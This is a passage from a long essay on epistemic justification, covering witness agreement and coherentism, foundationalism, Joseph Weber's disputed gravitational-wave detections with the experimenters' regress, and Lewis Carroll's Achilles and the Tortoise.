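The best-known image of coherentism comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. In his essay *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he denied that science can start from observation reports established beyond doubt, and compared us to "sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. Similarly, an astronomer may reject a reading because it conflicts with a well-tested theory, and later revise the theory because of other readings.

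Neurath's ship shows how people can correct their beliefs without a foundation, but not why beliefs that fit together should be true. As Olsson points out, a good novel also fits together, perhaps better than real life does. Coherentists therefore need a reason to treat coherence as a sign of truth, and many have looked for one in an example Lewis published in 1946.

### Ten suspects

Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report might be weak evidence, but he thought their agreement could make the story highly probable, because they would be very unlikely to agree if they were not telling the truth.

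In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), Roche discusses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise names one of the other nine suspects at random. Two witnesses who have not spoken to each other both name Smith.

In 1,800 such crimes, Smith would be guilty of 180, and the first witness would name him in half of these, or 90. Smith would be innocent of the other 1,620. The witness is wrong half the time and spreads his mistakes evenly over nine innocent people, so he would name Smith in one out of 18 of these cases, which is also 90. Smith is therefore guilty in half of the cases where the witness names him, so one report raises his probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5.

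The second witness also names Smith in 45 of the 90 cases in which he is guilty and in 5 of the 90 cases in which he is innocent. Both witnesses therefore name Smith in 50 cases, and he is guilty in 45 of them, so the two reports together raise the probability of his guilt to 0.9.

Now suppose that the witnesses are guessing, and that each names Smith in one case out of ten, whether he is guilty or not. The first names him in 18 of the 180 cases in which he is guilty and in 162 of the 1,620 in which he is innocent, so the probability that he is guilty is still 0.1. The second also names him in a tenth of each of these groups, so the probability stays at 0.1, as it would even if twenty such witnesses agreed.

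Twenty guessers are just as unlikely to all name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so their agreement is no evidence against him. This seems wrong at first because such agreement would be so rare. But anyone who heard twenty people name Smith would reasonably stop believing that they were guessing, as the calculation assumes. They might all have seen the crime, or all read his name in the same newspaper.

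Odds make the general rule easier to see. Smith's odds of guilt start at 1 to 9. Each report multiplies them by the probability of the report if Smith is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. For the better witness, this is 1/2 divided by 1/18, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 9 after one report and 81 to 9 after two. For a guesser, the multiplier is 1, so the odds don't change. Agreement therefore raises the odds only when the reports already have some credibility of their own. The table shows the probability that Smith is guilty when all the witnesses name him.

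| How often each witness is right | One report | Two reports | Three reports | Six reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 10% (guessing) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The reports must also be independent. If the second witness only repeats what the first told him, the probability stays at 0.5.

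### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis accepted that the reports need some credibility of their own. BonJour disagreed, and claimed that enough agreement would make a story credible even if all the witnesses were known to be habitual liars.

The second row of the table supports him to some extent. Even if each witness is wrong four times out of five, six who agree on Smith make his guilt very probable, because there are nine ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Roche thinks this is what BonJour meant, and that BonJour took a report without credibility to be one with no better than an even chance of being true. Lewis is right if a report without credibility is one that makes no difference to the probability of what is reported. The two claims are compatible when the phrase is given these different meanings.

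Olsson and Michael Huemer have both proved Lewis's claim for reports that are independent once it is settled whether the claim is true. Let A be the claim, and E₁ and E₂ the two reports of it. If neither report changes the probability of A, each is as likely when A is false as when A is true. Then:

P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | not A) = P(E₁ and E₂ | not A)

So the pair of reports is also equally likely either way, and tells us nothing about A.

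Many philosophers take this to support weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have a little support of their own, which coherence can increase. Roche replies that credibility is not the same as justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, whose reliable power of clairvoyance makes him believe that the President is in New York. Norman has no idea that he has this power and has no other evidence about the President. His belief makes it more probable that the President is there, but a coherentist can still say that the belief isn't justified, because Norman has no reason for it. This is a fair defense of coherentism, but it would not help Norman in an argument, since he could not appeal to the reliability of his belief without a reason to think it reliable.

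Huemer published his proof in 1997 and later decided that it did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he drops the independence assumption. Suppose that each of two witnesses names Smith in 10 per cent of cases, whether or not he is guilty. When he is guilty, either both name him or neither does, and when he is innocent, they never both name him. Neither report is evidence by itself, but the two together prove his guilt. Such witnesses are possible, but a coherentist needs some reason to believe that ours are like that, as Huemer had already pointed out in his review (2006) of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*.

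Oddly, when both witnesses fail to name Smith, this is evidence against him, because it happens in 90 per cent of the cases in which he is guilty and in 80 per cent of those in which he is innocent. To avoid this, Huemer redefines a report without credibility as one that doesn't change the probability of Smith's guilt if the other witness fails to confirm it. But if a confirmed report raises that probability and an unconfirmed one leaves it unchanged, then a report must raise it slightly before anyone has asked the second witness, because the second witness may confirm it. So on the usual definition, the witnesses had some credibility even before they agreed.

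Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, finds another exception, for witnesses who agree on incidental details. Suppose that each witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, that liars get everything wrong at random, and that the culprit wore a hat in one of ten equally likely colours. One witness who says "Smith, in a green hat" leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1. If a second witness independently says the same, the probability rises to 0.5, because liars would probably have named different colours. So agreement can make Smith's guilt more probable even though neither report does so alone. Still, the agreement adds to support that the first report had already given the whole story, hat included, by raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.1.

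### Is the more coherent story more likely to be true?

Even if coherence can't create credibility, one might expect a more coherent story to be more probable than a less coherent one when the sources are equally good. To test this, philosophers have tried to measure coherence. One measure, due to David Glass and Olsson, divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses both say "Smith", the Glass-Olsson measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 10. If both say "Smith, Jones or Brown", the Glass-Olsson measure still gives 1, but Shogenji's drops to 3.3 because agreement on a vaguer claim is less striking. Philosophers have not settled on one measure, and *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin 2023) proposes another.

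Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, argue that no measure based on probabilities can do what coherentists want. They compare two sets of three claims, each claim reported by its own independent source. Before anyone hears the reports, the probabilities are as follows.

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
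| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Suppose each source is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. After the reports, the probability that every claim is true is 0.61 for the first set and 0.65 for the second. If each source is only twice as likely to report a true claim, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.15, so the first set is now more likely to be entirely true. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the chance that only one claim is false matters most, and it is higher in the first set. Poor sources make two mistakes more often, which counts against the second set. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be true.

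In *Against Coherence* (2005), Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who give the same report. In a simple example, each witness either saw the crime and names the culprit, or guesses at random. If each has an even chance of having seen it, their agreement on one of ten suspects is correct with probability 0.93, and on one of two suspects with probability 0.90. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.60. So whichever agreement a measure ranks as more coherent will sometimes be the less likely to be correct.

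Bovens and Hartmann respond to their result by giving up the idea that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. A patient's symptoms are clearly more coherent if they all point to one disease than if they rarely occur together, but many comparisons may have no answer. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), they develop a ranking that leaves such pairs unranked.

Huemer objects that the comparisons are unfair. In the suspect example, the claim that the witnesses agree on starts out five times as probable with two suspects as with ten. He thinks that each claim should start with the same probability as its counterpart, and without such differences the proofs fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the more one holds fixed, the closer one comes to making coherence a guide to truth by definition. For example, once the claims' separate probabilities are fixed,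 a higher score on Shogenji's measure just means a higher probability that all the claims are true together, before any reports come in.

Huemer also denies that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Two witnesses who tell the same story are better evidence than one witness who tells it twice, even though the content is identical. This seems right, but it makes coherence depend partly on where the reports came from.

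Some coherentists reject the use of probability. Paul Thagard measures coherence by how well beliefs explain one another, and Ted Poston argues that the proof that coherence cannot create credibility depends on the probabilistic framework and does not apply to Thagard's theory. But Thagard gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so his theory is a form of weak foundationalism.

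The impossibility results don't rule out coherence as a rough guide to truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set of statements was usually the more probable one, for almost all the coherence measures in use. A detective can reasonably prefer the story that fits together, as long as he checks how good his sources are.

### Sources that vouch for themselves

He might try to answer that question by asking the sources. Jonathan Vogel, an American epistemologist, described the problem in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's petrol gauge but has never checked whether it works. She looks at the gauge and believes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She infers from these beliefs that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that it is reliable.

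Her conclusion is unsupported because a broken gauge would have passed the same test. She took her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two were bound to agree, as if she had counted one witness twice. A dipstick would have been a second witness, since its reading could have differed from the gauge's.

William Alston had discussed a broader version of the problem in the 1980s. Someone who wants to show that the senses are reliable may mention eye tests or successful predictions of eclipses, but people know the results only by looking and listening. Alston called such arguments epistemically circular because a person has to rely on the senses to accept the premises, even though the premises don't include the conclusion. The arguments therefore can't persuade anybody who seriously doubts the senses. A fortune-teller could defend her crystal ball in the same way, by looking into it to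 check whether its earlier predictions had come true.

Roxanne can avoid the circle, but some circles are unavoidable. We can check sight by touch and one person's memory by another's, but any check on perception as a whole has to use perception. Alston thought a circular argument might still justify a belief if the source was in fact reliable. He later added that it is reasonable to keep using the senses because we have nothing better to replace them with.

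A check of this sort can be worth making if it could fail. If I look at a distant tower twice, it may look round the first time and square the second. If it looks round both times, that is some evidence that it is round, provided that each look has some credibility. The evidence is weaker if the first look influences the second. Huemer mentions Olsson's example of memory, in which a person who remembers one thing, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to remember other things that fit with it. Ten memories of a childhood holiday may therefore be much weaker evidence than the reports of ten independent witnesses.

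### Two coherent sides

Coherentism has particular trouble with disputes in which both sides have coherent but incompatible systems of belief. If coherence is enough for justification, both sides may be justified, and neither has to change its view. Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection.

Suppose that two of the better witnesses name Smith and two equally good ones name Jones. The calculation gives each man a probability of 0.48 and leaves 0.05 for the other eight suspects together. If a fifth witness of the same quality names Smith, Smith's probability rises to 0.89. People who agree about the witnesses can settle the matter by finding another witness.

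But suppose Smith's accusers think the two witnesses who named Jones were only guessing, and Jones's accusers think the same about the two who named Smith. Each side then gives its own suspect a probability of 0.9, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Each side's low opinion of the other's witnesses also makes its own story more coherent, because it explains why anyone would disagree. A fifth witness may not help, since one side can call him a guesser too. The two sides could test the witnesses on crimes that have already been solved, if they can agree which crimes those are. Otherwise they disagree about what counts as evidence, and comparing the coherence of their stories won't resolve that.

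The British philosopher Susan Haack proposed a mixed view, foundherentism, in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993). She compares a person's beliefs to the entries in a crossword, where experience corresponds to the clues and reasons to the entries already filled in. A solver who writes CAT relies on both the clue for that entry and the letters from crossing words, and he can later correct either CAT or a crossing word. The entries support one another and none of them is basic, but the clues prevent him from filling the grid with words that merely fit together.

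Haack's view fits the witness calculation well, since the clues provide the credibility that the crossing entries increase. But it also faces a difficulty that Donald Davidson raised against foundationalists. An experience is not a claim, so it is unclear how it can be a reason for a belief rather than just a cause of one.

Her crossword also shows when two coherent sides will be stuck. On the day of the 1996 US presidential election, the *New York Times* printed a puzzle in which one answer was the winner's name. CLINTON and BOBDOLE both fitted, because each crossing clue had an answer to match either name. "Black Halloween animal" could be answered with CAT or BAT. Two solvers with different grids could have defended every entry, and neither could have shown that the other was wrong until the votes were counted.

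## Stopping at an observation: Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves

Foundationalists think a person can stop giving reasons when he reaches something he has observed, and they treat what he believes from observation as a basic belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, every other justified belief ultimately depends on basic beliefs. Howard-Snyder and Coffman, in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*, specify that a basic belief cannot owe its justification to the way a person's beliefs fit together. For most foundationalists, perception is the usual source of basic beliefs. If Colin asks Ruth why she believes it is raining, she can say she is looking at the rain.

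### Beliefs that rest on no other belief

The usual argument for basic beliefs works by elimination, like Aristotle's argument for premises known without demonstration. If endless chains and circles justify nothing, a justified belief must rest on beliefs justified in some other way. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that philosophers considered foundationalism almost trivially true for thousands of years. But the argument needs premises 3 and 4 of the trilemma, which infinitists and coherentists reject.

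The older entry also mentions a conceptual regress argument, about what "justified" means. If we explain a justified belief as one supported by another justified belief, we have used the word we were trying to explain. To avoid this, we need some kind of justification that doesn't come from a justified belief.

Foundationalists disagree about how secure a basic belief must be. Strong foundationalists require basic beliefs that cannot be mistaken. A physicist who reads five volts on a meter could have misread it, so he has to start from the belief that he seems to see a needle at five. He can hardly be wrong about that, but he then needs an argument from how things seem to what the meter shows. Moderate foundationalists accept that a basic belief can be mistaken, as long as it has enough justification of its own to support other beliefs when nothing counts against it. They would let the physicist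 start from the meter reading.

### Does an observer need a reason to trust himself?

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked this starting point in 1956. He argued that a person who says "this is green" knows that it is green only if his reports of green are reliable and he knows that they are. The report then depends on what he knows about his own eyesight, so his chain of reasons does not end with the report.

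BonJour developed this into a dilemma. Something must distinguish Ruth's belief about the rain from a guess, and the obvious difference is that she formed it by looking. If she needs a reason to think that beliefs formed by looking are usually true, her belief about the rain depends on that reason and is not basic. If she doesn't need one, then as far as she can tell, her belief is true only by accident, as a lucky guess would be.

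Reliabilists answer that she needs no such reason. On their view, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the person knows that it does. Ruth's eyes work, so it is no accident that she is right. BonJour invented Norman the clairvoyant as a counterexample to such views. In an argument, Ruth also has the same difficulty as Norman, because she cannot appeal to her eyesight if Colin doubts it.

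Huemer instead holds that if something seems true to a person, this gives them some justification for believing it, as long as they have no grounds for doubt. Ruth therefore doesn't need a reason to trust her eyes unless she has a reason to distrust them. This fits everyday practice well, but it allows a great many beliefs to serve as starting points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Alvin Plantinga's 1983 proposal that "there is a God" can be a foundational belief. Someone to whom it seems obvious that there is no God could claim to be just as entitled to that belief.

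According to *The Structure of Justification*, foundationalists who try to tie justification to truth have trouble drawing the boundaries of justification correctly. If a careful person's eyesight becomes unreliable without his knowledge, reliabilism implies that the beliefs he forms by sight are no longer justified, though he seems as reasonable as he was the day before. Huemer can say that the person is still justified, but then has to explain how that justification is connected to truth. Despite this dilemma, BonJour himself gave up coherentism in the 1990s and defended a foundationalism based on a person's awareness of his own experience.

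Both replies work best when nobody has a particular reason to doubt the observer. In the dispute over Joseph Weber's detectors, the observations came from a new kind of instrument that physicists had several reasons to doubt.

### What Weber's detectors recorded

According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, began trying to detect them in 1958. Bartusiak (2000) writes in *Bars and Measures* that Weber's colleagues expected the task to take a century, and that people at relativity conferences in the 1960s used to ask one another, "Has Joe Weber seen anything yet?"

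Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder that weighed about one and a half tons and had a natural frequency of about 1,660 vibrations a second. A gravitational wave near that frequency would make the cylinder vibrate slightly more strongly, and sensors on it turned the vibration into an electrical signal. But heat also kept the cylinder's atoms in motion, so the signal always fluctuated. Weber set a threshold and looked for moments when the signal crossed it, knowing that noise would sometimes cross it too.

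Weber therefore used two bars, one in Maryland and one about 1,000 kilometres away at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. A passing lorry might shake one but not both. Noise in the two bars would still sometimes coincide by chance. To find out how often, he compared the record from one bar with a delayed copy of the record from the other. Gravitational waves could not produce matches between events many seconds apart, so these matches gave him the accidental rate. If there were more matches with no delay, something had probably disturbed both bars at once.

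In 1969 Weber announced that he had evidence of gravitational waves and listed 17 coincidences, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016). The next year he reported that the signal was much stronger in some directions than in others. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, says the signal rose and fell every 24 hours and seemed to come from the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who later helped to build a rival detector, recalled that he and others were persuaded to try the experiment mainly by this pattern. But gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so the signal should have peaked every 12 hours, when the centre of the galaxy was overhead and again when it was underfoot. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared from Weber's data.

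Weber also reported about 1,000 times more events than calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Signals of that strength and frequency would have required many nearby events as violent as exploding stars, according to Lindley's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*.

A moderate foundationalist could treat "the pen jumped at noon" as a basic belief, and Weber's critics could have accepted it. They disagreed with him about what made the pens jump and how he chose which jumps to count.

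### The rival detectors and the programming error

In October 1973, Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* reported two failures to find Weber's waves. Richard Garwin and Levine, at IBM, had seen nothing in 18 days, and Anthony Tyson, at Bell Labs, had seen nothing in three months. Garwin and Levine had only one bar, but in *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973) they argued that waves frequent and strong enough to explain Weber's coincidences would have shown up in it. They concluded cautiously that either gravitational waves had not caused Weber's events of 1969 and 1970, or strong waves had become less frequent by 1973. Franklin counts six experiments that failed to confirm Weber's claim.

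Garwin was much less cautious in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a December 1974 letter to Physics Today. He wrote that the Maryland group had published "no credible evidence at all" of gravitational waves. The best known of his several reasons was a programming error that David Douglass, of the University of Rochester, had found the year before.

Weber's program divided the data into records of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If the signal from one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program wrongly matched that event with the next one from the other bar, whenever it occurred. Douglass examined a tape covering four days in June 1973 and found that this error had created nearly all the supposed coincidences on it.

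A second mistake concerned the clocks. Weber compared his data with data from Douglass's detector, but one laboratory had set its clock to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time. The events he matched were therefore four hours apart, and gravitational waves could not have caused them. He had reported an excess of coincidences of 2.6 standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and chance alone produces an excess of 2.6 or more about once in 200 tries. *Gravitational radiation detector magnetic tapes from Rochester and Maryland* (1974), a brief report from Weber's group on a week of such data, lists 391 coincidences against an expected 338 and warns that the Rochester group had not checked them.

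Garwin also suspected that Weber had chosen, perhaps unintentionally, the thresholds that gave the best results. To show the possible effect, Levine generated two streams of random numbers and cut them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations produced the most coincidences. This gave 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations, although the data contained no signal.

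The size of this effect is not surprising. The best of nine independent results is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Over 40 segments, the excess adds up to 60 times the standard deviation of one segment. Chance fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √40, or 6.3, times that of one segment. The total would therefore be about nine standard deviations too high. Levine's nine combinations overlapped, so they were not independent, and his excess was smaller.

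Weber replied to Garwin in the same issue. He wrote that he had never based a published result on computer analysis of one series of tapes alone, and that he had also used pen-and-ink records and counts made while the detectors were running. He said that the disputed tape still showed eight events a day after his group had corrected the program, and that other laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape. He also complained that IBM's bar had a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector.

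Garwin answered in Physics Today in November 1975, pointing out that the pen-and-ink evidence had never been published. Weber insisted that three independent scientists had checked the calculations and that the tape showed an excess of 5.7 standard deviations.

The programming error did not settle the matter by itself. It showed that a crucial piece of evidence had been wrong when Weber published it, but he could still claim that a signal remained in the corrected data. By then few people were paying attention. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists involved in 1972 and again in 1975, recalls that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber had seen the waves. Collins (2011) writes in *Gravity's Ghost* that Weber, who died in 2000, never changed his mind.

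### The experimenters' regress

Collins had argued in 1975 that it is very hard to settle a scientific controversy just by repeating the experiment. An experiment takes skill, and the only direct sign of that skill is getting the right result. But when scientists disagree about what the right result is, they cannot use it to decide who has the skill. A physicist whose rival finds no waves can always say that the rival did the experiment badly.

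He later called this the experimenters' regress. To know whether strong gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, we need a good detector. A good detector registers waves if they are there and nothing if they are not. So to know whether a detector is good, we must already know whether there are waves. Despite its name, this is a circle, like that of the driver who tests her petrol gauge by reading it. It is also a practical version of BonJour's dilemma, since a detector reading either needs a reason to support it or looks arbitrary to anyone who doubts the detector.

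The problem does not arise for every instrument. Writing together about their disagreement in 2016, Franklin and Collins mention Collins's example of a laser that can vaporise concrete. Everyone could tell whether the laser worked because they agreed on what it should do.

When a detector's success is not obvious in this way, experimenters usually test it by calibration, giving it a known signal and checking the response. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected the pulses. Collins argues that this need not have ended the regress, because one can dispute whether an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. A wave from space would act on the whole bar, for example, whereas an experimenter may push on one end of it. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused this kind of calibration.

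How long Weber could have held out depends on how much he could reasonably doubt the other detectors. A supporter of his might start out 90 per cent sure that strong waves are arriving, and give each rival detector an even chance of working. If a working detector always registers such waves and a faulty one never registers anything, there are two ways the first detector could register nothing. Either there are no waves (probability 0.1), or there are waves and the detector is faulty (0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45). After this result, his probability for the waves is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, while his probability that the detector works falls from 0.5 to 0.09, so he blames the detector, as Collins would expect.

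If r is the probability that each detector works, and the detectors fail independently, his probability for the waves after n negative results is:

P(waves) = 0.9(1 − r)ⁿ / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − r)ⁿ)

| Chance that each rival detector works | After one negative result | After six negative results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | under 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Six negative results should change Weber's mind if he gives each detector an even chance of working, but not if he thinks each is almost certainly faulty. They also should not change his mind if he thinks all six have the same fault, because they then count as one result and his probability stays at 0.82. To keep his belief, he needs a reason to distrust every rival detector or to think they share a fault.

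### How the dispute ended

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks the critics dealt with both possibilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he lists ways physicists argue that a result is correct. They calibrate the apparatus, rule out other explanations and look for the same result with different equipment. No fixed combination of these methods guarantees a correct result, but he argues that together they give good reasons to believe it.

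Weber's critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. If they shared a fault, it was most likely in their method of analysis, because they preferred a linear algorithm and Weber preferred a nonlinear one. So they also analysed their own data with Weber's method, and still found nothing. Calibration also counted against Weber, because neither he nor his critics could detect the artificial pulses with his method.

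Weber had answers to some of this. He admitted that the linear method was better for short pulses, and concluded that the real waves must come in longer pulses. According to Franklin, the physicist Ronald Drever had already looked for these without success. Weber had also suggested that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release, which would make the bar more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever's group tested this for two months by feeding in pulses too weak to cross the threshold, and none became detectable.

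In Collins's account, by contrast, most negative results were ambivalent at first, since a physicist who saw nothing could conclude either that there was nothing to see or that he lacked the skill to see it. Garwin was the first to say in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and this seemed to prompt others to say the same. Collins also found that physicists criticised one another's detectors, and Franklin and Collins note that only one of the six negative experiments escaped such criticism. Some of the scientists Collins interviewed judged an experiment partly by the experimenter's personality or the standing of his university.

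Franklin relies mainly on published sources, and these make Garwin look less important. The panel discussion of gravitational waves at a conference in Tel Aviv in June 1974 fills 56 printed pages, and Tyson's discussion of Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of one page. This is good evidence that the physicists had plenty of other things to discuss, but weaker evidence about Garwin's influence, because people do not always say in public what changed their minds. Franklin heard much harsher comments about Weber in conversation than he found in print.

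Collins's case is stronger for the years after 1975. In 1976 Weber published data meant to show that his excess appeared at many different thresholds, in direct answer to the charge that he had picked the best ones. Franklin reports that nobody tried to refute it, and adds that the only way to check it may have been for another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data. Physicists had stopped taking Weber's work on gravitational waves seriously. This was a sensible way to save time after so many failures, but it left his argument about the thresholds unanswered.

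Franklin and Collins disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Franklin says that the physicists made a reasonable judgement without following formal rules. Collins denies ever claiming that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He claims that the negative results did not force anyone to reject Weber's, and strictly speaking he is right, because Weber could always add another assumption. But by 1975 Weber's supporters would have had to explain away six negative results, a successful calibration and a series of mistakes in Weber's own analysis. Judging by the table, they could do this only by trusting the other detectors very little, and they had no good independent reason for such distrust.

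Franklin also warns against generalising from this case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he argues that in most experiments the artificial signal is clearly a fair substitute for the real one. Weber was looking for something no one had ever detected, with an instrument he had invented for the purpose, so the regress had more force in his case than in a routine measurement.

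### What LIGO added

In September 2015, two much larger detectors in Louisiana and Washington state, known as LIGO, recorded gravitational waves from a pair of merging black holes. Each detector uses lasers to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre tunnels. The waves changed those lengths by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. The two detectors recorded the same pattern about seven thousandths of a second apart, and it matched what general relativity predicts for two black holes spiralling into each other.

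This removed some reasons to doubt that anyone could detect such waves. Astronomers already had evidence for them from a pair of orbiting stars, one of them a pulsar, which were losing energy at the rate the theory predicted. But *Relativistic Lighthouses* (Kennefick 2014) describes sceptics who accepted the theory for sources such as these stars but denied that it held for detectors on Earth. LIGO had found nothing by then, which encouraged them.

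Franklin (2017) asked whether LIGO was right to call its result the first direct detection, given the earlier evidence from the pulsar. The pulsar evidence is useful for the regress because it came from a radio telescope, which could be wrong for quite different reasons from a bar or laser detector. A similar check came in August 2017, when LIGO and a detector in Italy recorded waves from two colliding neutron stars and a satellite picked up a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky about two seconds later. Anyone who doubts the detectors now has to explain the matching signal from a satellite that works on different principles.

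LIGO makes it even less likely that Weber was right. It is far more sensitive than his bars were, and it has not found several powerful bursts a day. His defenders could say that the bursts have stopped since the 1970s, as Garwin and Levine once allowed might have happened by 1973, but they would need a reason to believe it.

We can learn much less from the discovery about why physicists rejected Weber's claim. They could have been right for bad reasons, just as Colin could hold the right view about the fence because he dislikes Ruth. Social influence did not disappear in 2015 either. Nautilus' *Gravity's Kiss* describes how television news treated the detection as no more doubtful than the moon landing, although hardly any viewers could have checked it.

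Franklin and Collins now agree that acceptance of a scientific result always has some social component. They still disagree about method and about what particular physicists intended, including how much Garwin's intervention mattered. Unpublished letters and laboratory notebooks from the 1970s might help resolve these disagreements, but further detections of gravitational waves will not.

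## Disputing the step from premises to conclusion: Lewis Carroll's Achilles and the Tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who wrote the Alice books and taught mathematics at Oxford, imagined a dispute in which one side accepts every premise the other offers and still won't accept the conclusion. The two sides agree about the evidence, unlike Weber and his critics, who disagreed about what their detectors had picked up.

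### A race-course that gets longer

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* starts where a famous paradox leaves off. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno had argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, because he would have to cover infinitely many distances first. In Carroll's story Achilles has overtaken the Tortoise anyway and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another course, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps, although it has infinitely many steps and each is longer than the last. It takes its example from the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

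- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles says that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise describes two readers who might not. One doubts A and B, but agrees that Z would be true if they were. The other accepts A and B, but doesn't agree that Z must then be true. Achilles admits that logic does not yet require either reader to accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to treat it as the second reader and force it, by logic, to accept Z.

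Achilles therefore asks the Tortoise to accept what the second reader doubted. It agrees, as long as he writes it in his notebook:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles thinks he has won, but the Tortoise points out that someone might accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore writes down D, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and the Tortoise accepts that too. When it still refuses Z, Achilles protests that Logic would take it by the throat. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic has to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with "several millions more to come".

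The piece appeared in *Mind*, a leading philosophical journal, and philosophers now treat it as a classic. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a response to it in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to a puzzle he published in *Mind* the year before.

### Premises and rules

Ruth questioned each reason Colin gave, but the Tortoise accepts all of Achilles' premises, so the usual answers to the trilemma do not help Achilles. A foundationalist could treat A and B as basic beliefs, or an infinitist could find an endless chain of reasons for each, and the Tortoise would still refuse to move from them to Z. Adding more premises does not bring Achilles any closer either. In the bacterium's ancestry, each further generation made the disagreement about the far end matter less. Here the disagreement is about the step from the whole list of premises to Z, which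 remains however many he adds.

Achilles makes his mistake early, when he agrees that a reader who rejects C need not accept Z. Z already follows from A and B, so a reader who accepts A and B is committed to Z whether or not he has noticed that it follows, and C was never a missing premise.

C resembles a rule of inference, but Achilles has written it in his notebook as a premise. A premise is a claim from which an argument starts, whereas a rule of inference permits a step from some claims to another. The best-known rule, modus ponens, permits the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Achilles needs this rule to get from A, B and C to Z. If he writes the rule down as well, he has one more premise and still needs a rule for using it.

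Gilbert Ryle (1945) drew the usual lesson from this in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He describes a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but cannot see that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil repeats this but still cannot see it, and another "if" statement doesn't help. Ryle says that the pupil lacks a skill, not a piece of information. Knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to move from some claims to others, and a person shows this knowledge by reasoning well, whether or not he can state the rule. Similarly, a bad chess player may memorise every maxim a good player can teach him and still play badly.

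Ryle supports this with his own regress. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, nobody could ever begin. He compares this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

He is right about the pupil, but the Tortoise is a different case because it reasons very well. It uses modus ponens when it argues that it needn't grant Z until it has granted E, that it hasn't granted E, and that it therefore needn't grant Z. Achilles could point this out, but the Tortoise would probably ask him to write it down as another premise.

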